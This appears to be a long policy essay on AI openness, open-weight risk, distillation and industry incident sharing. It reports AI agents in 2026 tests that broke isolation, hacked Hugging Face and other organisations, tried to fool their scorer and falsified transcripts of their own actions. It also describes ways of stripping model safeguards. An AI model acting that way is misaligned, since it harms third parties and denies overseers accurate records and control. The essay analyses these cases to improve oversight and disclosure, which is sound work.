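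All these factors favor publishing software bugs. Attackers can often find a bug on their own, the software's maker can usually fix it within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix. Security researchers therefore tend to publish the bugs they find, usually after warning the maker.

A flaw in a lock can be hard to fix once it has been published. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is an extreme case, because the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour defend itself against one.

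Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is often more like locks than software, because it imitates people and so exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. A program that detects fake voices would help, but it might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes raise false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade detectors. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news for research, found that the articles its detector missed were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector was trained on many new examples.

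They tentatively conclude that publication in AI makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They argue from examples, without counting attacks on either side. They also leave out the economic and scientific benefits of publishing, which could outweigh a loss of security.

The contrast with software has since weakened. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 report on security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Published fixes have always shown attackers where to look, but if a model can write the attack this cheaply, users are safe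 only if the update reaches them first. The experiment proves that such attacks are possible, but not that criminals are using them.

### The risk that a release adds

A fair assessment of open weights should measure their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond what people could do without them. Dangerous information may already be on the internet, and criminals may already have tools that work. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the assessment into six steps and applies it to two kinds of misuse. Its findings, summarized roughly below, describe the situation in early 2024.

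| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Hackers and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
| **Risk without open models** | Attackers already use automated tools | People use Photoshop, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| **Existing defences** | Layered security and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
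| **What open models add** | No known successful use by attackers | Non-experts can easily make images of a specific person, and several cases have caused clear harm |
| **New defences** | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | The models run on a phone, so stopping their spread isn't feasible |
| **Assumptions** | Defenders keep the better tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

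They judge the marginal risk to be low for the search for flaws and considerable for the images. Nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released in either case, but the cases differ in how much the models add to older tools and how well defenders can respond.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. These studies weren't necessarily wrong about the danger, but on their own they didn't show that open models had increased it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on the day of release isn't enough, because users can weaken a model's safeguards later.

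The low rating for software flaws needs reconsidering. It was based on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved, and the Firefox result casts doubt on that.

Marginal risk also has a more general weakness, which is that small increases compound. If ten developers release models in turn, and each makes a certain attack 5% easier than the last one did, together they make it 63% easier. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think researchers should ignore the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. But if a rival is about to release an equivalent model, a developer that holds back alone achieves little, so this advice works best when developers agree to follow it.

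### How far behind open weights are

How much an open-weight release adds depends partly on how close it is to the best closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests of cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and gives a general estimate from other organisations' data in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Each figure below is the age of the closed models that the best open ones could match.

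| Date | Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI | General capability | 4–8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

AISI's July figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks and they have no defenders. For most of 2025, open models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months on cyber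 skills.

The gap may have widened again since then. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its July result didn't predict whether open models would match them. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. Epoch AI's October figure is also consistent with a wider gap, but it uses a different measure from AISI's, so the two figures can't establish a trend.

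The lag may also be longer than the general figures. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may be because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly. The figures also leave out models that developers use only internally.

Still, a lag of about four months is uncomfortably short in Bostrom's example. If a leader stopped for six months to work on controls and open models kept up their pace, anyone could download a model better than the leader's before that work was finished. Whether open models would keep up their pace depends on how they got so close. Companies that mostly copy the leader would soon slow down because they would have little left to copy, but those that do their own research would continue to improve their models.

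The lag figures don't distinguish these cases because they measure the size of the gap, not its cause. They also don't show that publishing weights narrowed the gap, since followers have also had more computing power, more experienced staff and access to the leaders' products. During the lag, defenders can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards.

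After that time, attackers may also pay less. AISI calculated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models always solved.

### What happens after release

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users. It can do none of this with a copy that someone else runs in private. The main safeguard left in such a copy is its training to refuse harmful requests, which AISI says people can often reverse easily.

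Experiments provide good evidence that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples, can weaken its safeguards. Researchers test the model before and after fine-tuning. Because little else has changed, they can attribute the loss of refusals to the fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident, and notes that standard tests often miss the damage.

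Some open models have few safeguards to begin with. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but asking again a few times was enough to get past these refusals. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. These results reflect how the developers trained the models and don't show that release removed any safeguards. Closed models have weaknesses too, so a fair comparison would consider how well their safeguards work in practice.

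There is less evidence of actual misuse. Intimate images are the best-documented harm. Özcan and colleagues also mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibits. In July 2025 they reported no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models but warned against treating this as proof of safety. They are right to be cautious, because a closed model's developer may have records of misuse, while misuse of a private copy may leave no trace. The known cases show that people used open models to do harm, but not how many would have done the same harm with another tool.

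Open weights have also made independent safety research possible. With the weights, researchers can examine and change a model's internals, and can repeat an experiment years later because nobody can withdraw the model. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal activity. When they erased this direction, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it express malicious views on unrelated subjects. This happened in both a closed model and an open one, and other researchers soon reproduced it in much smaller open models to study what was happening inside them.

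Both studies changed one thing and measured the result, so they identify causes. Arditi's finding also gave people a quick way to strip safeguards from any open model, which is the kind of double use that Shevlane and Dafoe describe. It is harder to say how much safety research would be lost without open weights. Researchers could do some of it inside companies or through supervised access, but outsiders would then need a company's permission to study its models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even with open weights, tracing a model's biases to their origin requires the training data, which developers of open models often don't release.

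Openness could make AI systems more alike or more varied. Bostrom feared that developers who share code would build systems with the same hidden flaw, while Kapoor and colleagues expect customised models to behave more differently. They could both be right, since adapted copies of one model may do different jobs and still fail in the same way under attack.

### How developers became more secretive

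In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the larger versions in case people used them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released bigger versions in stages and the full model that November. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security, where researchers report a flaw to the software's maker before they tell the public.

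Many researchers objected to withholding the model. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said such models weren't dangerous, then later said they were, but that this was a reason to publish them. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that many more people may be able to copy a result from a paper than could have had the idea themselves. They also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since states may not need the help but many others do.

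At the time of the full release, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger may have been small from the start, or the delay may have helped.

By March 2023 OpenAI was withholding much more. Citing competition and safety, it left the model's size, design and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, along with the computing power and data used to train it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and now waited six months before publishing those it considered strategically important.

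These companies' move from open to closed resembles Bostrom's proposal to start open and close later, but he wanted developers to close when openness became dangerous, whereas these companies closed as their research became commercially valuable. Both changes may have happened at about the same time, but when a company cites both reasons, outsiders can't tell which one led it to close.

Secrecy hasn't kept followers far behind the leaders. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Later estimates, which use different methods, are mostly at the low end of that range or below it. The lag might have been shorter if the leaders had published everything, but followers clearly had other ways to learn.

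### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects its answers. It may discard the wrong ones. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers. The developer needs permission to use the teacher, or a way around the restrictions, but it doesn't need the teacher's weights or code.

A student model learns more if the teacher model also shows its reasoning, because the student can then copy each step towards the answer. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 by training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own reasoning model, R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, without a teacher, it solved 47%. The comparison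 nearly isolates the teacher's effect, at least for models of this size.

A company that sells access to a model therefore also discloses something about how to build one, which gives it a commercial reason to hide the model's reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage. Other leading developers have since restricted access to their models' full reasoning.

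When developers publish only summaries of a model's reasoning, outsiders lose a useful means of scrutiny. The full reasoning can reveal that a model is about to deceive someone, or that it has noticed it is being tested, even when the final answer looks harmless. In the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic had to leave out tests that depended on reading the reasoning of OpenAI's models. A summary is a poor substitute because it can omit the sentence an investigator needs. Developers could show the full text to vetted assessors and bar them from using it for training, which would protect most of its commercial value. Ordinary users and most academics would still see only summaries.

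Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it, because rivals can still train on the answers. Some developers also warn each other about attempts to copy their models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than American models on cyber attacks. One possible reason is that distillation can copy only what the original model outputs, and the leading American models refuse many requests for working attacks.

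### Sharing technology in return for restraint

In all these cases, followers get technology without promising anything, whereas under the pact that Stafford and Trager study, they would have to promise restraint in return.

In their model, two states do research, and each has some chance of making a discovery in every period. One discovery will be a transformative form of AI that ends the race, but nobody knows which. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing. The pact reduces accidents because only the leader experiments, and the laggard receives technology the leader has already tested.

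Paying the laggard not to race wouldn't work as well as sharing technology with it. If the laggard received a single payment, it could race anyway. If it was paid in instalments, it would expect the payments to stop once the leader was too far ahead to catch, so it wouldn't agree. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

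However, the gap has to be the right size when the transformative technology matters a great deal and ordinary advances are moderately valuable. In one numerical example, the winner gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a leader that keeps it and 0.45 to each state if they share it. The pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries.

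The condition depends on how much ordinary advances are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race with or without a pact. If they are worth a great deal, no pact can hold, because any gap wide enough for the laggard to accept one is too wide for the leader to keep it. In an extension of the model, a pact can hold even if the two sides observe each other imperfectly.

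Stafford and Trager's historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries with nuclear weapons help others with civilian nuclear power in return for a promise not to build bombs. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager believe that civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo them, but acknowledge that military alliances also played a part, so the small number of nuclear states doesn't show what the bargain itself achieved. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a lively debate about whether the arrangement has done more harm than good, and some critics believe that civilian help spread weapons technology.

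AI companies would find it hard to know whether the gap was right. The model measures the gap in discoveries, while the available estimates are in months, and four months could represent one important idea or several. The model also has only two players, so a leader with a dozen rivals might need an agreement with most of them. It assumes that shared technology causes no accidents, which is more plausible for a tested method than for weights that a rival can retrain.

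The leader must also have something to trade. A laggard has little reason to make concessions if it can download a nearly equivalent model or copy one by training on its answers. A leader that wanted such a pact would therefore have to keep some valuable research private until the other side agreed.

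## Sharing incidents, threats and vulnerabilities

A developer that keeps its research private can still tell others when something goes wrong. It might warn them about a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, a group trying to break into its computers, or a test in which a model did something nobody had authorised. Rivals train similar models and run them in similar ways, so a failure at one company is often possible at the others. Such a warning does little to help a rival build a better model. But it can bring lawsuits and bad publicity on the company that gives it, and it may reach people who want to cause the same failure on purpose.

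### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of findings and warnings among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority, usually because a law requires it, that an event has met a defined threshold. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, which the affected company mostly does itself and under time pressure.

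Suppose a company discovers that someone has used its model to attack a hospital's computers. Incident response is cutting off the attacker's account and helping the hospital recover. Reporting is telling a regulator before the legal deadline. Sharing is describing the attacker's habits to other developers so that they can look for the same person among their own users.

The Forum wants companies to report only events above a clear threshold, and to leave near misses and odd signals to voluntary channels. If regulators receive a notice about every anomaly, they will struggle to find the serious ones. If telling a rival about a problem creates a duty to tell the regulator, companies will tell their rivals less. The Forum also warns against deadlines that force a company to explain an incident before it has found the cause. It runs only voluntary channels, and told a US government workshop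 in May 2026 that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

The Forum unsurprisingly prefers narrow rules, since its members would have to file these reports. Its reasons are still plausible, but near misses can be the most useful warnings, and the public may never hear of them under this arrangement.

### What the Forum's members have agreed

In March 2025 every member of the Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The companies taking part in 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories:

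- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is behind them and what traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in making biological weapons, attacking computers or acting autonomously.

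The last category overlaps with news about progress. A company that tells five rivals its unreleased model is good at cyberattacks also reveals something about how strong the model is. The Forum tries to limit the damage by restricting what members may do with the information. It lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and detecting intruders, all of which must serve safety or security. But no restriction on use can prevent a company's executives from learning that a rival is ahead.

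The Forum has described only in outline how companies share a warning. If a team at one company finds prompts that get past several companies' safeguards, and the finding fits one of the categories, the team can send it with the prompts through the Forum's confidential channel to the people who build defences at other companies. Those recipients can then test the prompts on their own models and adjust their filters or training. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged simpler briefings for researchers at other companies on jailbreaks that Anthropic published and on OpenAI's reports about misuse.

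AI developers could learn of flaws sooner by pooling what they find, as attackers already do when they swap jailbreaks online. Suppose, for illustration, that six companies' models share a flaw, and each company has a 10% chance of finding it in any month. A company working alone takes ten months on average to find it. If whoever finds the flaw tells the others, the chance that at least one company finds it in a given month is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, and the average wait drops to about two months. The benefit shrinks if the models have different flaws or if all the companies search in the same places.

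In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions about subjects such as biology or computer security that could be asked for good or bad purposes. By May the Forum was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

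Outsiders can't check this, because the agreement isn't public. The page *FMF Information Sharing* lists three notices about the scheme. None gives the number of warnings, the time they took to arrive or an example of a danger that one averted. The notices also don't show whether every member has contributed. A company could receive every warning and give none, though in a group of six the others would probably notice.

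It is reasonable for the Forum to keep the contents of warnings secret, since a public library of working jailbreaks would mostly help attackers, but secrecy about the totals is harder to defend. The Forum could publish the yearly number of warnings in each category, the typical delay between finding a flaw and sharing it, and the proportion of warnings that led a recipient to change something, without naming any company or flaw. It could also report its progress on its plan to include other frontier developers. The three companies with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) are all outside the agreement.

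### Joining forces against copying

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members were also using the Forum to defend themselves against distillation by Chinese competitors. According to the story, which Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies were sharing information to detect distillation attempts that break their terms of service. The report relied largely on unnamed sources, though OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

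A company can spot some copiers by the large number of questions they send, but a copier that spreads its questions over several companies will look less suspicious to each. If the companies share what they observe, they are more likely to recognise the same customer or pattern of questions.

The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, presented distillation as a security problem to a US House subcommittee in June. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) argued that a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. This is plausible, but the companies also have a strong commercial motive. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit.

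A shared commercial interest makes this kind of cooperation easier to sustain than most, but it is less clear whether the cooperation makes AI safer. It may preserve the leaders' head start, which helps if they use the time to work on controls, as in Bostrom's example of the six-month delay. It may also deepen hostility between American and Chinese developers, which usually raises the danger in race models. The companies haven't shown how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, so nobody can say how much time the defence gains. For now they share less than they might, partly because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

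### How one disclosure led to another

The Forum's exchange is private, but several developers publicly disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026, and their accounts include enough dates to show who prompted whom. The table is based on first-hand reports by OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
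| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a cybersecurity test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents intrude into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
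| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to search its own records |
| 24 July | Anthropic has found three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the organisations affected |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did not know who had attacked it when it published its notice. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent and had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the notice, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a separate alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that the same traces appeared in both investigations. That connection would have been harder for either company to make alone, and the notice had given OpenAI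 a reason to call.

OpenAI therefore told the public a day after it had worked out what had happened, but it had known parts of the story for much longer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the shutdown on 5 July didn't realize the agents were communicating with each other, although another team had seen signs of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

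No agreement between companies would have fixed this, because a company can't pass on a warning that hasn't reached the right people inside it.

Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began reviewing its records in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months, and it took a day to find once someone looked. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

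This case is unusually good evidence that a disclosure can reveal harm at another company. Anthropic might have found the incidents eventually, but it hadn't in three months. It waited three days to tell the victims and six to tell the public. It also had little chance of keeping the incidents quiet, since any of the three organisations could have gone public after learning of them.

OpenAI's public announcement, rather than the Forum's private channel, seems to have prompted Anthropic's search. Both companies belong to the Forum, but Anthropic credits the announcement and doesn't mention the Forum. If OpenAI privately told other members about its earlier troubles, the warning did not lead Anthropic to search before 23 July.

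Other disclosures followed. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Meta acknowledged its own incident on 5 August, and Google did so in September, after a press report. The dates alone can't show that OpenAI's or Anthropic's openness prompted these disclosures, and the press report may have had more influence on Google's.

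In September Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company found four tests in which models had reached the open internet, one more than in July. The same outside partner had built all four. The partner in the July incidents was Irregular, a security company, which called for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem" in a statement quoted in KSAT's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Outside testers like Irregular often work with several developers. If a tester makes a mistake, its other clients need to know, but an agreement limited to developers leaves the tester out.

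Anthropic also used the details OpenAI published to build simulations of the Hugging Face incident, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It deliberately trained one model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a reward, and that model tried to break out of its simulated test and attack other systems. None of Anthropic's ordinary models behaved as badly. A short notice that an incident had occurred would have been enough to start Anthropic's search, but not to run this experiment.

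Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check before each test that the environment is sealed, to tell the model plainly what is off limits, and to watch it as it works. It also asks them to confirm that each task can be solved. This last request fits OpenAI's experience with the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

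### What outside investigators added

OpenAI also let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the incident. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and took no payment from the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

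Wijk and colleagues also came to a different view of the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes attempts to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many were confident that their tasks were impossible and hoped to pass by deceiving it. OpenAI's shorter summary also describes some of this. The difference matters to a developer deciding what to fix, because hiding the answers more securely would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

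For anyone who relies on incident reports, their most worrying finding is that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsified entries. The falsifications they saw were small, but a company that investigates its own models by reading transcripts, as Anthropic did, has to assume that the transcripts are accurate. Future investigators will need a second record that the model can't alter.

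The investigation dealt mostly with the week before 13 July, and left out the earlier incidents, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned remedies. These were the parts most likely to embarrass OpenAI's management. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general terms of the arrangement, although the investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. In a comment on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader criticised OpenAI for these terms and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the agency that investigates American air accidents.

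METR has since argued for fuller inquiries that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a quicker first inquiry to establish the basic facts.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

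A crash in December 1974 showed the American aviation industry the danger of keeping a safety warning inside one company. A TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

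The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, set up the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975. It soon handed the system to NASA, because pilots were unlikely to confess their mistakes to an agency that could punish them. NASA removes the names, analyses the reports and sends out alerts. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected roughly two million reports.

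Airlines also pool data from their aircraft. In a programme that began in 2007, the non-profit MITRE holds the records of dozens of airlines and removes identifying details. Each airline can compare itself with the whole industry without seeing any named competitor's figures. AI developers could use a similar arrangement to compare, for instance, how often their agents go outside the limits of a test.

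The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions, reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. After a crash in February 2009 that killed 50 people, American passenger airlines had no comparable disaster until January 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this came from sharing. The national data pool opened only in 2007, so it can't explain most of the fall over the previous decade. Airlines were also installing better systems to warn of high ground and other aircraft, and improving their engines and training. Nearly all the large American airlines took part, so there is no group of non-sharing airlines to compare them with. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that the risk also fell worldwide, from one death per 2.7 million passenger boardings in 1998–2007 to one per 7.9 million in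 2008–2017. Many countries with newer or weaker reporting schemes contributed to that fall.

Another limit of sharing is that people may not act on the information in time. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that existing records showed 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a commercial aircraft and a helicopter had come within about a nautical mile of each other near the airport, with less than 400 feet of vertical separation. In 85 of these cases they were much closer. The FAA hadn't acted on these reports and data in time. OpenAI had the same problem on a smaller scale in May and June.

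### Does disclosure help software makers or attackers?

Computer security offers better measurements than aviation because flaws become public at different times, so researchers can compare what happens before and after each disclosure. Ashish Arora and co-authors produced the best-known studies.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, and from a security website. They found that once a flaw was public, a company that hadn't yet fixed it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. If the chance of a fix stays constant over time and half of all secret flaws are fixed within 100 days, then half of public flaws would be fixed within about 40 days. Companies also fixed severe flaws faster. The study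 is observational, so flaws that became public early may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but a second dataset gave consistent results.

Another study by the group found that companies fix a flaw sooner when other companies' products share it. This is encouraging for AI because one jailbreak often works on several models.

*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) analyses attacks on computers that researchers had set up as bait. On average, public flaws with a fix attracted more attacks than flaws that were still secret or had no fix. After allowing for the passage of time, Arora and colleagues found that releasing a fix for a known flaw reduced attacks at first. When a fix revealed a secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined.

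These results suggest a rough test for when to disclose a flaw. The harm a flaw does before it is fixed depends on how often attackers use it and how long it stays open. If disclosure cuts the time to a fix to 40% of what it was, total harm falls as long as attacks become less than two and a half times as frequent. The test leaves out people who install the fix late, who suffer most from the increase in attacks.

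Fixing a flaw can be easier or harder for AI developers than for software makers. A company that runs a model on its own computers can update a safeguard for every user at once, but a fix may never reach copies of an open-weight model. A jailbreak is also harder to fix than an ordinary bug, because training a model to resist one prompt may leave it open to a reworded version. Publishing the exact prompt therefore helps attackers more than defenders, at least until developers have a defence against the whole family of similar prompts. The evidence is about twenty years old and concerns attacks by humans. Given the Firefox experiment, it seems likely that the jump in attacks after disclosure could now be larger and come sooner.

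### The price of telling, and how to lower it

Security researchers usually wait before publishing a flaw, to avoid tipping off attackers. CERT normally gives a company 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, allows 90. In 2022 it reported that companies had taken an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. The deadline probably helped, though companies may have become faster for other reasons too. An open-ended delay would remove the pressure that made disclosure useful in Arora's study.

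Developers can disclose incidents like those of 2026 in stages. OpenAI announced the basic facts within a day and published the technical details five weeks later, after it had shut down or repaired the systems involved. The first notice was enough to prompt Anthropic to check its records. Other companies mainly need to know what kind of failure to look for, and that information seldom helps an attacker much.

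Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement when OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, but The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A less forgiving victim might have sued, and a cautious lawyer might advise the next developer to say as little as possible. Meserole also asked Congress to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government.

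Protection from liability could encourage developers to share incidents, but it would make it harder for the people they harm to get compensation. Aviation offers a sensible compromise by protecting honest reports of mistakes but excluding accidents and crimes. An AI developer could receive protection for sharing a near miss, such as agents that reach the internet during a test and do nothing further. If the agents go on to break into another company, the developer should still be liable for the damage, even if a court can't use its voluntary safety analysis against it. Otherwise, a company could avoid paying for harm by reporting it. Sharing incidents with rivals also shouldn't replace reporting them to the authorities. OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed a formal process for disclosing significant incidents to the government, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to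 stress-test each other’s AI models*.

The loss of reputation may be smaller than companies fear. In Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Admitting that a model can hack a well-defended company also advertises the model. The same article reports that some experts thought the attention OpenAI received had given Anthropic an opening to admit its own mistakes. Anthropic's announcement listed the ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, most of them flattering to Anthropic. Disclosing second does less damage to a company's reputation, which gives every company a reason to wait for another to disclose first.

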